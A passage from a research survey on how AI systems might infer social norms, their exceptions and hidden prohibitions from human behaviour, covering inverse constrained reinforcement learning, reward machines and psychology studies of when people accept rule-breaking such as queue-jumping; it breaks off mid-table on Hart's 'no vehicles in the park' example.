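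Kasenberg and colleagues tested norm inference on demonstrators who followed no norm. In 50 trials on a four-by-four grid, each demonstrator maximised a randomly generated reward, and the learner looked for formulas that described the demonstrator's behaviour. In many cases, a learner that obeyed those formulas earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator.

They measured IRL's failure on the consent task but did not report a run in which norm inference recovered the consent norm. They say that it could do so in principle, but that the search would take a long time because the formula is complicated. Norm inference also needs a list of basic facts from which to build formulas. If consent is not on the list, no search will find a norm about it, and the authors acknowledge that such a list may not be available in reality.

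### When one norm gives way to another

When a clerk breaks the returns policy to keep a promise, the apparent exception may be a conflict between two norms in which she followed the stronger one. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, estimate each norm's weight from behaviour. They take a list of norms as given and assume that the person minimises the weighted sum of her violation costs. Their algorithm adjusts the weights so that the behaviour predicted under the Boltzmann rule diverges as little as possible from the observed behaviour.

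An observer can learn the relative weights of the clerk's two norms only from occasions when she cannot satisfy both. If she accepts one late return to keep one promise, keeping the promise outweighs one breach of the policy. If she accepts three late returns to keep a single promise, keeping it outweighs three breaches.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the algorithm on a three-by-three grid. An agent starts in the bottom-left cell and should spend as much time as possible in the top-left cell but avoid the cell between them. Its moves go wrong 20% of the time. The algorithm was given ten episodes of ten steps for each set of weights, and its list of norms also included two decoys, the opposites of the real norms.

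| True weights (reach good cell, avoid bad cell) | What the agent does | Recovered weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | Goes straight through the bad cell | 0.668, 0.332 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | Goes round through the centre | 0.324, 0.673 |
| 0.08, 0.92 | Goes round by the far side | 0.082, 0.898 |
| 0.06, 0.94 | Gives up on the good cell | 0, 0.934 |

In the first three cases, the recovered weights reproduced the agent's policy exactly. In the last, they produced the wrong policy in some cells, and the algorithm gave a decoy a weight of 0.066. The algorithm cannot recover exact weights, because a range of weights produces the same behaviour. For example, the agent goes straight through the bad cell whenever the weight on avoiding it is less than about 1.82 times the weight on reaching the good one.

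An observer who knew only the norm against entering the bad cell would have to call the agent's entry in the first case a violation or an exception. An observer who knew both norms and their weights could say that the norm still applied and that the agent broke it to follow the other. Unlike a system with only a reward function, a system with these weights could report which norm it broke, so that somebody could apologise.

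But this interpretation depends largely on the list of norms. Accepting a torn coat returned late is a conflict between two norms if the list contains "refuse late returns" and "never charge customers for the shop's faults", but it is merely an exception if the list contains "refuse late returns unless the goods are faulty". If somebody adds "help your friends", the algorithm will fit a weight to it that makes the clerk's favouritism look like a principled compromise.

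Weights also cannot represent a norm that takes absolute priority over another. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum, which excludes strict priority except in trivial cases. Suppose a clerk must never risk breaking a promise just to save the shop money. If the penalty for a broken promise is W, a clerk who follows a weighted sum will take a risk q of breaking one to save an amount m whenever qW is less than m. However large W is, some risk is small enough to meet that condition. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method has the same limitation because it also adds up weighted penalties.

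### Faster methods for larger settings

The time to compute the weights grows exponentially with the number of norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say makes the method impractical on real systems. Later work from Scheutz's laboratory, *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, uses much simpler norms. If demonstrators always take the same action in a state, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats each as permitted. It treats any action it has never seen as forbidden until it has evidence to the contrary.

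The researchers tried this in a simulated supermarket, with 1,000 trips to the shopping baskets. The learner found an obligatory action in 278 of the 349 relevant squares, so it had few choices left to explore. It reached the baskets almost every time from the start of training, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 episodes to become reliable. A maximum-entropy IRL method took about 50 hours on the same task, but it recovered a reward similar to the demonstrator's.

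Many of these obligations are not norms in the usual sense. The demonstrator was a program trained to reach the baskets quickly, so a step that looks obligatory may only be the shortest way there, as the paper acknowledges. The method would also handle exceptions badly if the state left out the reason for them. If a clerk accepted one late return because the coat was torn, and the state recorded only that the return was late, the method would treat accepting any late return as permissible.

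To find norms that extend over time, the learner compares places that different shoppers visited and looks for facts that changed between them. From two complete shopping trips, it inferred that a shopper must at some point have a basket, put food in it, pay and leave. These conclusions are sensible, but they rest on only two trips. If both shoppers had also happened to pick up a newspaper at the same stand, the learner would have inferred that this was an obligation too.

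In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues keep reward functions but learn a separate one for each norm. A neural network estimates how much each norm counts in the current context. In one simulation, a waiter crosses a 15-by-15 room to the kitchen and should approach guests who want something and avoid those who don't.

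Separating context from state saves a great deal of computation. If each of five guests may or may not want something, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Adding these combinations to the state multiplies the computation in each round by 32² = 1,024, according to Guo and colleagues' formula. Their method uses one reward for each guest and one for the kitchen, which multiplies it by only six. In a second simulation, a supply car had to help a marathon runner who stopped at any of five supply points and keep away when the runner only passed through. Their method learned the difference from 500 demonstrations, but a Bayesian IRL method with the same data did not.

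The saving requires that the learner can observe the context and that its own actions do not affect it. These assumptions fit guests better than promises. A clerk's promise is part of the context for a later return, but she made it herself, and it influences her decision on Friday only if a record of it has been kept since Monday.

### Learning what to remember

A *reward machine* keeps that record within the reward function. *FORM* (2025) describes it as a finite-state machine that changes its internal state when certain events occur and uses that state as a memory. After the patient's first signal, the consent norm needs only two states, "consent" and "no consent", and her signals move the machine between them. Giving care earns 1 in the "consent" state and −1 in the "no consent" state, and withholding care earns the reverse. The bus also needs two states, one for each direction of travel.

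*Learning Reward Machines* (2021) showed that an agent can learn a reward machine from its own experience, but that agent receives rewards while it learns, and an observer in IRL does not. One solution is for a designer to write the machine and leave its rewards blank. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Zhou and Li, 2022) fills them in from a few demonstrations. The designer must then already know which past events the machine should track.

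Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer the reward machine itself from expert behaviour, after adding the history to each demonstration. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, assume even less, since their learner receives no rewards, internal states or labels for the events that matter. They show which trajectories are sufficient to learn the machine, and reduce the data needed by letting the learner request continuations of particular trajectories. They test the method on grid worlds.

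These results weaken Kasenberg and colleagues' reply to the engineer. A designer who doesn't know what to add to the state can have a learner work it out, at least in small problems. But according to *FORM*, learning a machine quickly becomes infeasible as the number of internal states or observable events increases. With four internal states and ten kinds of event, there are 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, ways for events to move the machine between states, not counting the choice of rewards.

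A learner with memory also has more ways to explain a mistake. Suppose the clerk finds refusals tiring and tends to give in after four difficult ones in a row. A model based only on the current return has to treat her lapses as noise. A reward machine can count refusals and assign a reward for accepting the fifth return, so it can represent her fatigue as an exception to the norm. A learner that queries continuations, as Shehab and colleagues' does, could request her response after four more refusals. She would probably give in again, which would raise the learner's confidence that it had found a rule.

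## Inferring prohibitions from what people refrain from doing

Most methods for inferring norms start from what a person does. But many norms are prohibitions, and people who follow them leave no action to record. Other methods therefore use knowledge of what a person wants to look for easy ways of getting it that she never takes.

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* (ICRL) starts from a known reward function. The observer works out how a person would pursue that reward without restrictions, compares this with what the person actually does, and attributes the difference to a *constraint*, a limit on the states the person may enter or the actions they may take. A *hard* constraint rules out a state or action altogether, unlike a penalty, which a large enough reward can always outweigh.

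### Forbidding one cell at a time

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) builds its method on maximum-entropy IRL, in which a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Suppose a woman crosses a small square from A to C every day. She moves one cell at a time, up, down or sideways, and never enters a cell twice.

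```
G  H  I
D  E  F
A  B  C
```

Each step has a reward of −1, and β = 1. Eleven routes lead from A to C. The model predicts that she will walk straight through B 67% of the time and take A–D–E–F–C 9% of the time. She takes A–D–E–F–C on all ten recorded days.

Let K be a set of forbidden cells. The probability of the record is then

P(record | K) = Π exp(R(route)) / Z(K)^N

The product is over the N recorded walks, R is a route's total reward, and Z(K) adds up exp(R) over every route that avoids K. Forbidding a cell she never entered leaves the numerator unchanged and can only shrink Z(K), so the walks she did take become more probable. The algorithm has four steps:

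1. List the cells that no recorded walk enters, here B, G, H and I.
2. For each one, add up the probabilities of the routes that pass through it.
3. Forbid the cell with the largest total, and recalculate the probabilities of the remaining routes.
4. Repeat until forbidding another cell would hardly improve the fit.

| Cell she never entered | Predicted share of walks through it | Share once B is forbidden |
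|---|---|---|
| B | 87% | 0% |
| H | 6% | 29% |
| G | 4% | 19% |
| I | 4% | 19% |

Forbidding B raises the predicted probability of her actual route from 9% to 71%. The KL divergence between the recorded and predicted routes, which the algorithm uses to measure fit, falls by 2.07. Forbidding H next would reduce it by another 0.34. In their main experiments, Scobee and Sastry stopped adding prohibitions when the improvement was 0.1 or less, so with their threshold the algorithm also forbids H.

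But H may be ordinary paving that she has no reason to visit. If she favours short routes more strongly than the observer assumed, with β = 2, she would skip H on 95% of walks even if she were free to enter it. Forbidding H would then improve the fit by only 0.05, and the algorithm would stop at B. If the observer assumes too low a β, the algorithm can therefore infer a prohibition when she is only avoiding a pointless detour.

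Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time because, if the algorithm could forbid any combination of states and actions, the best fit would always be to forbid everything absent from the recorded behaviour. The step-by-step search still rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of constraints of the same size.

In a test on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm found most of the true constraints. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which someone heading for the bottom right-hand corner would hardly ever do anyway. A second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor. A reward function already learned from walks across the empty floor provided a baseline for how people moved without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also marked three cells that were not part of it.

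Counting visits works only when the states can be listed. For driving, *How To Not Drive* (2021) trains a model to estimate how closely a situation and action resemble those in expert demonstrations. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* samples routes from a learned model of unrestricted behaviour and estimates how often they would violate each candidate constraint. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's objective and replaces the list of forbidden cells with a function that scores how permissible each action is. Training alternates between finding the best policy under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint where that policy differs from the expert's.

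### What happens to an exception

Suppose a town has a memorial stone set into its paving, and people step on it only to lay flowers. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can forbid only what every demonstration avoids. If one person steps on the stone to lay flowers, the algorithm cannot forbid stepping on it, even if a thousand other demonstrations go around it. If the researcher discards that walk as a failed demonstration, the algorithm forbids stepping on the stone, and a system that obeys the constraint will never lay flowers there. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge the requirement that every demonstration satisfy the constraint, and suggest relaxing it in later work.

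More detailed features would help only partly. With features for faults and friendships, the algorithm could learn that the clerk never accepts a late return unless the item is faulty or the customer is her friend. A prohibition inferred from this pattern would still permit her favouritism.

Another option is a *soft* constraint, which people may sometimes break. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a budget:

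expected discounted total of c(s, a) ≤ ε

Here c is the cost of taking action a in state s, and ε is the budget for the total cost. The constraint is hard when ε is the lowest possible total, usually zero, and soft when ε is higher. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) assumes the reward is known and adjusts the cost function until the system behaves like the experts. The experts need to stay within the budget only on average.

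A budget can match how often someone departs from a rule without capturing her reasons. Suppose each late return the clerk accepts has a cost of 1, and she accepts 20 in every hundred, which sets the budget at 20. If a system earns reward for grateful customers, it will accept late returns from the 20 most grateful, whether or not their goods are faulty. Giving faulty goods a lower cost would fix this, but the learner would again need information about the faults.

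Traffic shows why researchers want soft constraints. Many drivers speed occasionally, and a single recorded instance would prevent a hard-constraint method from learning the speed limit. Gaurav and colleagues tested their method on real highway driving as well as on simulated robots. Recorded traffic is harder to interpret than a simulation because the drivers' true constraints aren't recorded. A model that closely matches their behaviour has captured how they drive, including any habitual speeding.

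*DRIVE* (2025) treats permissibility as a matter of degree. It gives each change in a car's situation a cost φ and assumes that expert drivers make that change with a probability proportional to exp(−φ), so frequent changes get low costs. If the experts often roll through stop signs at empty junctions, the model will give this a very low cost, even though common behaviour is not always accepted.

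Learners also need to know what to do after breaking a constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, criticise methods that judge a whole trajectory by multiplying the safety scores of its steps. Fifty steps that each score 0.95, for example, have a combined score of only 0.08. One doubtful step can also make a whole trajectory seem unsafe, so the learner becomes too cautious. Conversely, a high reward can make a trajectory look attractive despite several doubtful steps. Their method evaluates each step separately. It penalises states unlike those in the demonstrations but assigns value to actions that lead back to safe states, so an agent that has left them can learn to recover.

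### Why an action may be missing

Someone may never take an action because it is forbidden, pointless or impossible, or because she never thought of it. Scobee and Sastry deliberately use "constraint" for both prohibitions and physical limits. In their example, a general model of cars allows speeds of up to 500 km/h. On a particular road, the law limits a car's speed to 100 km/h and its engine limits its acceleration to 4 m/s². Both limits explain why some driving never appears in the record.

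An observer could try to separate the four explanations by changing the situation:

| Why she never does it | If doing it became much more useful | If someone pointed it out |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | She still refrains, unless this counts as an exception | No change |
| Pointless | She does it | No change |
| Impossible | She still does not do it | No change |
| Never thought of | She may still overlook it | She does it if it is worthwhile |

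These tests do not distinguish prohibited actions from impossible ones. The observer also needs to know what the person is physically able to do, or to see how others react when somebody does what she avoids.

A learner may not need to know why people avoid something in order to act safely. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes an expert who takes a longer route because a lion occupies the shorter bridge. A learner that knows nothing about the lion can still infer that it should avoid the bridge. But if the lion leaves, the expert will start using the bridge, whereas people who avoided it out of custom would continue to do so. A learner that knows only to avoid the bridge cannot predict which of these will happen.

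### Why the observer has to know the goal

Different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Suppose the middle row of the square is shaded, and the woman values each shaded cell at 1. Her usual route takes four steps, at −1 each, and crosses three shaded cells, for a total of −1. Walking through B takes two steps, for a total of −2, so she would go around B even if she were allowed to step on it. An observer who thinks she only wants a short walk will wrongly infer that stepping on B is prohibited.

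Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) methods usually assume that the reward is known. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that they look for the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the observed behaviour. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) describe the same problem for a robot with a known controller that ignores safety. If the expert departs from that controller for some reason other than safety, the learner can mark safe states as forbidden.

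Observing several tasks helps distinguish a prohibition from a preference. If people who want shade, people in a hurry and people approaching from other directions all avoid B, a shared prohibition becomes more plausible than a separate preference for each of them. Multi-task methods search for a single constraint that explains what everyone avoids, but they usually still assume that each person's goal is known.

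Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. They simulated two kinds of walker on small grids, one that liked grass and one that liked rocks. Neither could enter water. The learner received ten walks from each kind, mixed together without labels. It estimated which kind of walker had produced each walk, fitted separate preferences for each kind, and then searched for constraints that both shared.

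On a five-by-five grid, the method inferred constraints with a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that do not learn preferences. Modelling two kinds of walker explains little of this improvement. Over 50 repetitions of a separate test, the error was 0.023 with two kinds and 0.027 with one, a difference much smaller than the variation between repetitions. The method also marked some ordinary cells as forbidden because neither walker had visited them.

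The walkers had different preferences but the same constraints. The method considers forbidding a cell only if nobody entered it, so it cannot represent a prohibition that only one group accepts. If half the people in a town walk round a memorial stone on principle and the other half walk over it, the method does not infer the prohibition.

### Learning without unsafe examples

Learners often need examples of forbidden behaviour to find where a prohibition begins, but collecting them may be dangerous. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a system that generates such examples from safe demonstrations. The system learns how actions change the situation. It then makes small random changes to an expert's actions, predicts the results, and keeps as examples the changed actions that would have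 earned more reward than the expert's.

If the expert always chooses the best permitted course of action, any better course must break a constraint, because the expert would otherwise have chosen it. The system trains a neural network to classify these better courses as forbidden, and also requires the demonstrations to satisfy approximate mathematical conditions for optimality.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions as the area in both divided by the area in either. Their method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 and 0.379 for two earlier methods that had also received data that might contain violations. In tests on five simulated robots, their constraint learner used 50,000 recorded steps by experts, while the earlier methods also had 200,000 steps by less reliable policies. Their method reduced the average number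 of violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE, the main earlier method for learning constraints from fixed data, but earned less reward on three of the five robots.

The argument depends heavily on the expert being optimal. In a simpler test, the system was given the type of constraint, a boundary, and had to estimate its position from a single demonstration. The true position was −3. The system estimated −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for another, and Zhang and colleagues link the larger error to a demonstration that was further from optimal. A person who misses an opportunity would cause the same problem, so a shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts would seem to be prohibited from buying them.

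### When a breach can no longer be avoided

Even with a perfect expert and a known goal, a learner may not recover the prohibition itself. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *failure set*, the states in which a breach has happened, from the *backward reachable tube*, which also includes the states from which a breach is inevitable. For a driver in a forest, the failure set contains collisions with trees, while the tube also contains every combination of position and speed from which she can no longer avoid one.

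An expert who never hits a tree also never enters the tube, because entering it would lead to a collision. Her best policies are therefore the same whether the tube is forbidden or only collisions are, so we cannot tell from her driving which of the two she is avoiding. Qadri and colleagues prove that if the expert's behaviour is varied enough to reach every state outside the tube, an ideal learner recovers the whole tube.

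One experiment tested this with a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle. An agile version could change its speed and direction by up to 1.5 units, while a less agile version was limited to 0.7. From about 200 demonstrations per version, the learner inferred a region that resembled that car's tube, which was larger for the less agile car. The agile car's tube was close to the obstacle itself, which may explain why researchers who tested agile systems thought they had recovered the true constraint.

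A prohibition inferred from one vehicle's behaviour may transfer poorly to a vehicle that brakes differently. Suppose a car approaching a red light at 10 metres per second can slow by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. A lorry that brakes half as hard needs 20 metres. A learner that has watched only lorries will treat being 15 metres from a red light at that speed as forbidden. A car that obeys this constraint will brake much earlier than it needs to.

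Transfer works better in the other direction. If the demonstrator can stop almost instantly, the learned constraint is close to the real one, and a lorry can use it to work out its own braking distance. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from demonstrators with different abilities and keeping only the states forbidden for all of them. For the car and the lorry, this would shorten the forbidden stretch to 10 metres, and adding a bicycle would shorten it further.

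Beth took a detour because she knew she would give in and buy a doughnut if she passed the shop. If an observer treats her detour as evidence of a constraint, walking past the shop will seem forbidden. A system could then steer someone with more self-control away from a good route.

The distinction also affects how a system handles exceptions. If a police officer waves traffic through a red light, drivers may cross the line and no longer need to brake before it. A system that has learned only to avoid the last 20 metres can't connect those two facts, so it needs a separate exception for the approach to the line.

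The tube is still useful when the system has the same abilities as the demonstrator. Yang and Sibai use it to train safety filters, which change a controller's actions only when the system is about to enter the tube. In four simulated settings, their filters did better than existing methods and about as well as filters trained on the correct safety labels.

### What people have left behind

An observer with no recording of anyone's actions can still learn from the state people have left the world in. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Rohin Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a fragile vase in the middle. Somebody has been using the room and the vase is still intact, which suggests that she has been walking round it. The robot should therefore walk round the vase too, without being told.

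Their method considers the different pasts that could have led to the present state:

P(state | reward) = Σ P(past | reward)

The likelihood of an observed state is a sum over all the pasts that end in it. Suppose someone who doesn't care about a vase has a 30% chance of knocking it over each time they cross the room, while someone who cares never does. After ten crossings, the careless person would leave the vase intact with a probability of 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028, so an intact vase favours the careful explanation by about 35 to 1. After one crossing, the ratio is only 1.4 to 1. The observer therefore needs a good estimate of how long people have been there and what they could have done.

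The researchers tested the idea in small simulated environments. In one, the robot learned to avoid the vase, and in another it inferred from apples in a basket that someone wanted them collected. It could not learn to protect a vase that the person had been too far away to break, because an intact object is evidence of restraint only if someone could have damaged it.

Exceptions may leave traces too, but refusals to make them may not. In the shop's stockroom, an observer might find the twenty late returns that the clerk accepted, fifteen of them faulty. The eighty customers she refused took their goods home and left nothing there, so judging from the stockroom alone, she would seem to accept every late return. To correct for this, the observer needs a model of what her refusals leave behind.

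### Rules that seem pointless

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that apparently pointless rules also carry information. They call a rule, such as a ban on brown shoes at work, *silly* if it has no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. People who depend on important rules, such as a rule against theft, need to know whether others will enforce them, but may seldom see one broken. Silly rules give them frequent, low-stakes opportunities to see whether the group enforces its norms.

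Suppose bystanders object to 60% of breaches in groups that enforce their norms and 20% in groups that don't. Each objection multiplies the odds that the group enforces its norms by 3, and each silence halves them. If a newcomer sees ten people break a rule against brown shoes and hears bystanders object to six of them, the odds rise by a factor of 3⁶ × 0.5⁴ ≈ 46. It might take her years to see ten thefts.

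In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that silly rules made groups more robust and more adaptable when something made members less confident in enforcement. They suggest that AI systems may need to represent such rules to fit into human groups. A designer who removes the rules to simplify a model would lose the evidence they provide.

Constraint inference can detect silly rules quite easily. If brown and black shoes are equally comfortable, the model predicts that half the staff will wear brown. If nobody does, adding a constraint against brown shoes doubles the probability of each observation and reduces the KL divergence by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, well above Scobee and Sastry's threshold. But the staff may wear black only because the local shop sells nothing else. Seeing someone object to a brown pair is better evidence of a norm than never seeing a brown pair.

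The argument assumes that groups that enforce trivial rules also tend to enforce important ones, which may not be true of every group. If the clerk's colleagues object to her brown shoes within an hour but say nothing for years about her letting friends return items late, they may accept the favouritism, or they may never have noticed it.

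## Whether people's exceptions follow a pattern

A learner can extend the clerk's exception for faulty goods to a new case only if her exceptions follow a pattern. Without one, even a hundred known exceptions would not help it predict the next. Philosophers disagree about whether moral judgements follow such a pattern, and psychologists have measured how far people's judgements about breaking rules follow one.

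### The dispute about moral rules

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argues that nobody can write down what a good person knows. His argument has three main premises:

1. However carefully someone writes a set of moral rules, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically seems plainly wrong.
2. A good person is still consistent, and people with a similar upbringing can see that she is treating like cases alike.
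3. Being consistent does not require a rule that anyone could state. McDowell takes this premise from Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following.

He concludes that moral competence is a trained sensitivity to what matters in each situation. In later work he adds that an outsider who doesn't share people's concerns may find nothing in common among the acts they call cruel or kind. If so, an observer who records only dates, prices and friendships might be recording the wrong things.

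Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of this position, which philosophers call *particularism*. He argues that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. If a woman has borrowed a book from a friend, that is normally a reason to return it to him. But if she learns that he stole it from a library, Dancy thinks that having borrowed it gives her no reason at all to return it to him. He infers that moral thought does not depend on principles. But a principle can include its own conditions, such as "return what you borrow unless the lender stole it", so his argument also needs the premise that the list of conditions never ends.

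Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) with an argument about learning:

1. Two acts that are alike in every descriptive respect cannot differ in whether they are right.
2. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples, and then apply it to new cases in ways that others understand.
3. If right acts had no descriptive pattern in common, the examples would give a learner nothing to go on.
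4. So right acts have a descriptive pattern in common.

Particularists usually reject the third premise. They say that right acts may share only their rightness, and that a well-brought-up person learns to recognise it. This leaves it unclear how she does so, because her senses give her only descriptive information, from which her brain has to reach a verdict. Still, the argument shows at most that people can learn the pattern. They may manage it because they share dispositions that a machine lacks, just as they settle on addition even though the sums they have done also fit other rules.

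### Stating a rule and learning it

The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because a pattern can be easy to learn but hard to state. Most people recognise a friend's face at once but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to find him in a crowd. A neural network can also learn to recognise faces from photographs.

Exceptions can also follow a rule that is easy to state but impractical to learn from examples. Suppose a shop accepts late returns only when an encryption program, using a secret key, turns the receipt number into an even number. An observer could not predict the shop's next decision from any realistic number of past ones.

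McDowell could therefore be right that nobody can write the rules down, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith could also be right that people's judgements have a pattern. A learner needs only the pattern, though a written rule matters to anyone who wants to check what it has learned. If people share a pattern, they should largely agree about cases that are new to all of them, and measurable features of those cases should predict their answers.

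### Jumping a queue

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, tested this with the rule against jumping the queue, which everyone can state. They wrote 25 short scenarios, set at a deli, outside a single bathroom or at airport security, in which somebody has a reason to go to the front. Participants said whether that was acceptable. They also estimated how much better or worse off it would leave the person jumping the queue and the first, middle and last people in it, and said what would happen if everyone in the same situation did the same.

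The shares below come from the paper's appendix. The fractions there imply 400 respondents, but the main analysis included only 301. Each respondent saw one of the three settings.

| Setting | Reason for going to the front | Share who allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Deli | Is diabetic and urgently needs sugar | 89% |
| Deli | Dropped a soup spoon and needs another | 85% |
| Deli | Wants more tap water | 56% |
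| Deli | Wants to buy another soda | 31% |
| Deli | Wants to order a sandwich | 21% |
| Bathroom | Is about to vomit | 86% |
| Bathroom | May have left a jacket inside | 80% |
| Bathroom | Only needs to wash their hands | 46% |
| Airport | Has a flight in 20 minutes | 59% |
| Airport | Left a jacket at the check-in counter | 50% |
| Airport | Has a flight in 3 hours | 19% |

No shop or airport publishes a list like this, yet the answers are far from random, and they don't fit a simple amendment to the rule either. Awad and colleagues considered one that lets people go to the front unless they want the main service, such as buying food at the deli. Under that amendment the diabetic customer would have to wait, because she wants to buy food, but most people let her go to the front. Only 31% let a customer go to the front with a string of questions about next week's catering order, even though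 he doesn't want to buy food.

The reasons also matter more than the general level of tolerance, which varies between samples. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) assembled similar cases as a test for language models. In it, 88% of 86 people allowed the diabetic customer to go ahead, almost the same share as in the other study, but only 5% allowed the traveller with three hours to spare, compared with 19% in the other study.

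Of all the estimates people gave, the one about what would happen if everyone jumped the queue correlated most strongly with whether they found the act acceptable. The estimated benefit to the person jumping the queue had no detectable influence. People were also stricter at the airport than in the other settings.

To predict individual answers, Awad and colleagues built a model with three layers, for the scenario, the person's estimates of its effects, and the verdict. For each estimate, the model looks up how most people with the same scenario and a similar estimate answered. It then takes a majority vote across the estimates and uses the setting to break ties. The appendix also allows a comparison with simpler predictions:

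| Prediction | Share of answers it gets right |
|---|---|
| Everyone always allows it | 58% |
| People allow it unless the person wants the main service | 56% |
| Everyone gives the majority answer for that scenario | 72% |
| Best model, using each person's own estimates | 78.7% |

The simple amendment does worse than assuming people allow everything. Knowing the scenario adds 14 percentage points, and knowing how a particular person sees its effects adds about 7 more. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, also reached 78.7%, so the result does not depend on the three-layer design.

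The test was easier than the one a learner of unstated exceptions would face. The model learned separately from answers about each reason, so it could not make predictions about a reason missing from its data. It also needed people's reported estimates, which someone watching a queue would not have. People who had already decided on a verdict may have adjusted their estimates to fit it. Asking for the verdict before or after the estimates made no significant difference in any scenario, but that does not rule this out.

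### What if everyone felt free to do it?

A procedure that people can apply to any reason would explain how they deal with new ones. One candidate is *universalisation*, which moral philosophers associate mainly with Immanuel Kant. People using it consider what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, rather than if everyone actually did it. If everyone became a dentist there would be no farmers, but everyone is already free to become one and few people want to.

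Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested the idea with stories about a fishing village. A fisher is considering using a new, more effective hook. A few such hooks do no harm, but if seven people use them, the fish population collapses. The researchers varied how many other villagers would like to use one. If everyone who wanted to use the hook felt free to do so, the fish would survive if only two others were interested, but the population would soon collapse if fifteen were.

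People found it less acceptable for the fisher to use the hook when many others would want one. The effects of his act alone can't explain this difference, because one more hook does no harm in either village. Nor can a learned rule, because the hook is imaginary. Levine and colleagues reported comparable judgements in children. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of the field, interprets universalisation as a way of working out what everyone could agree to.

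The participants knew exactly how many hooks the lake could bear, but in ordinary life they would have to work out such consequences themselves. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, therefore showed people clips from a simple video game in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the line to reach it sooner. The game had 39 maps. On some, everyone could have left the line without trouble, for instance because there were several wells, while on others a narrow path would have jammed.

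To measure this, the researchers simulated all eight characters heading straight for the water, choosing their steps by the Boltzmann rule with very little noise. They also measured the actual effects of the one character's move on total waiting time, on inequality and on anyone it delayed. Then 49 people judged whether the move was acceptable, without any prompt to think about everyone doing it.

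Both kinds of measure helped predict participants' judgements. On one map, a character slips into a narrow path ahead of the others. This reduces the total waiting time, makes the outcome more equal and delays others only slightly, but participants still judged it wrong. If everyone did it, the path would jam and everyone would wait longer.

Universalisation can also explain the deli case. Few people drop their spoons, and fetching a new one takes seconds, so the queue would barely slow down if everyone who dropped a spoon went to the front. But if everyone who wanted a sandwich went to the front, there would be no queue.

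Asking the same question about the clerk separates two exceptions that predicted her decisions equally well. If every clerk felt free to take back faulty goods late, the shop would pay for the faulty goods it sold, whereas if every clerk felt free to take back goods late from friends, the thirty-day limit would apply only to strangers. Universalisation could therefore supply part of the prior that a learner needs.

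However, the answer depends on how the learner describes the act. "Accepting late goods from a friend" and "accepting late goods from someone I know to be honest" may describe the same decision, but a shop could tolerate the second much more easily. The evidence also comes from a narrow group. *How universal is universalization?* notes that earlier studies of rule-breaking had tested only English-speaking residents of the United States.

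### No vehicles in the park

Universalisation concerns the consequences of an exception, but people also interpret rules by their wording and purpose. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the standard example in 1958, a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Lon Fuller replied that people must consider a rule's purpose even when its wording is clear. If veterans wanted to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, nobody could decide whether the rule forbade it without asking what the rule was for.

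Wording and purpose can come apart in both directions. If the rule is there to keep the park quiet and safe, the cases look like this:

| | Defeats the purpose | Does not defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Within the wording | A car taking a short cut | The memorial truck |
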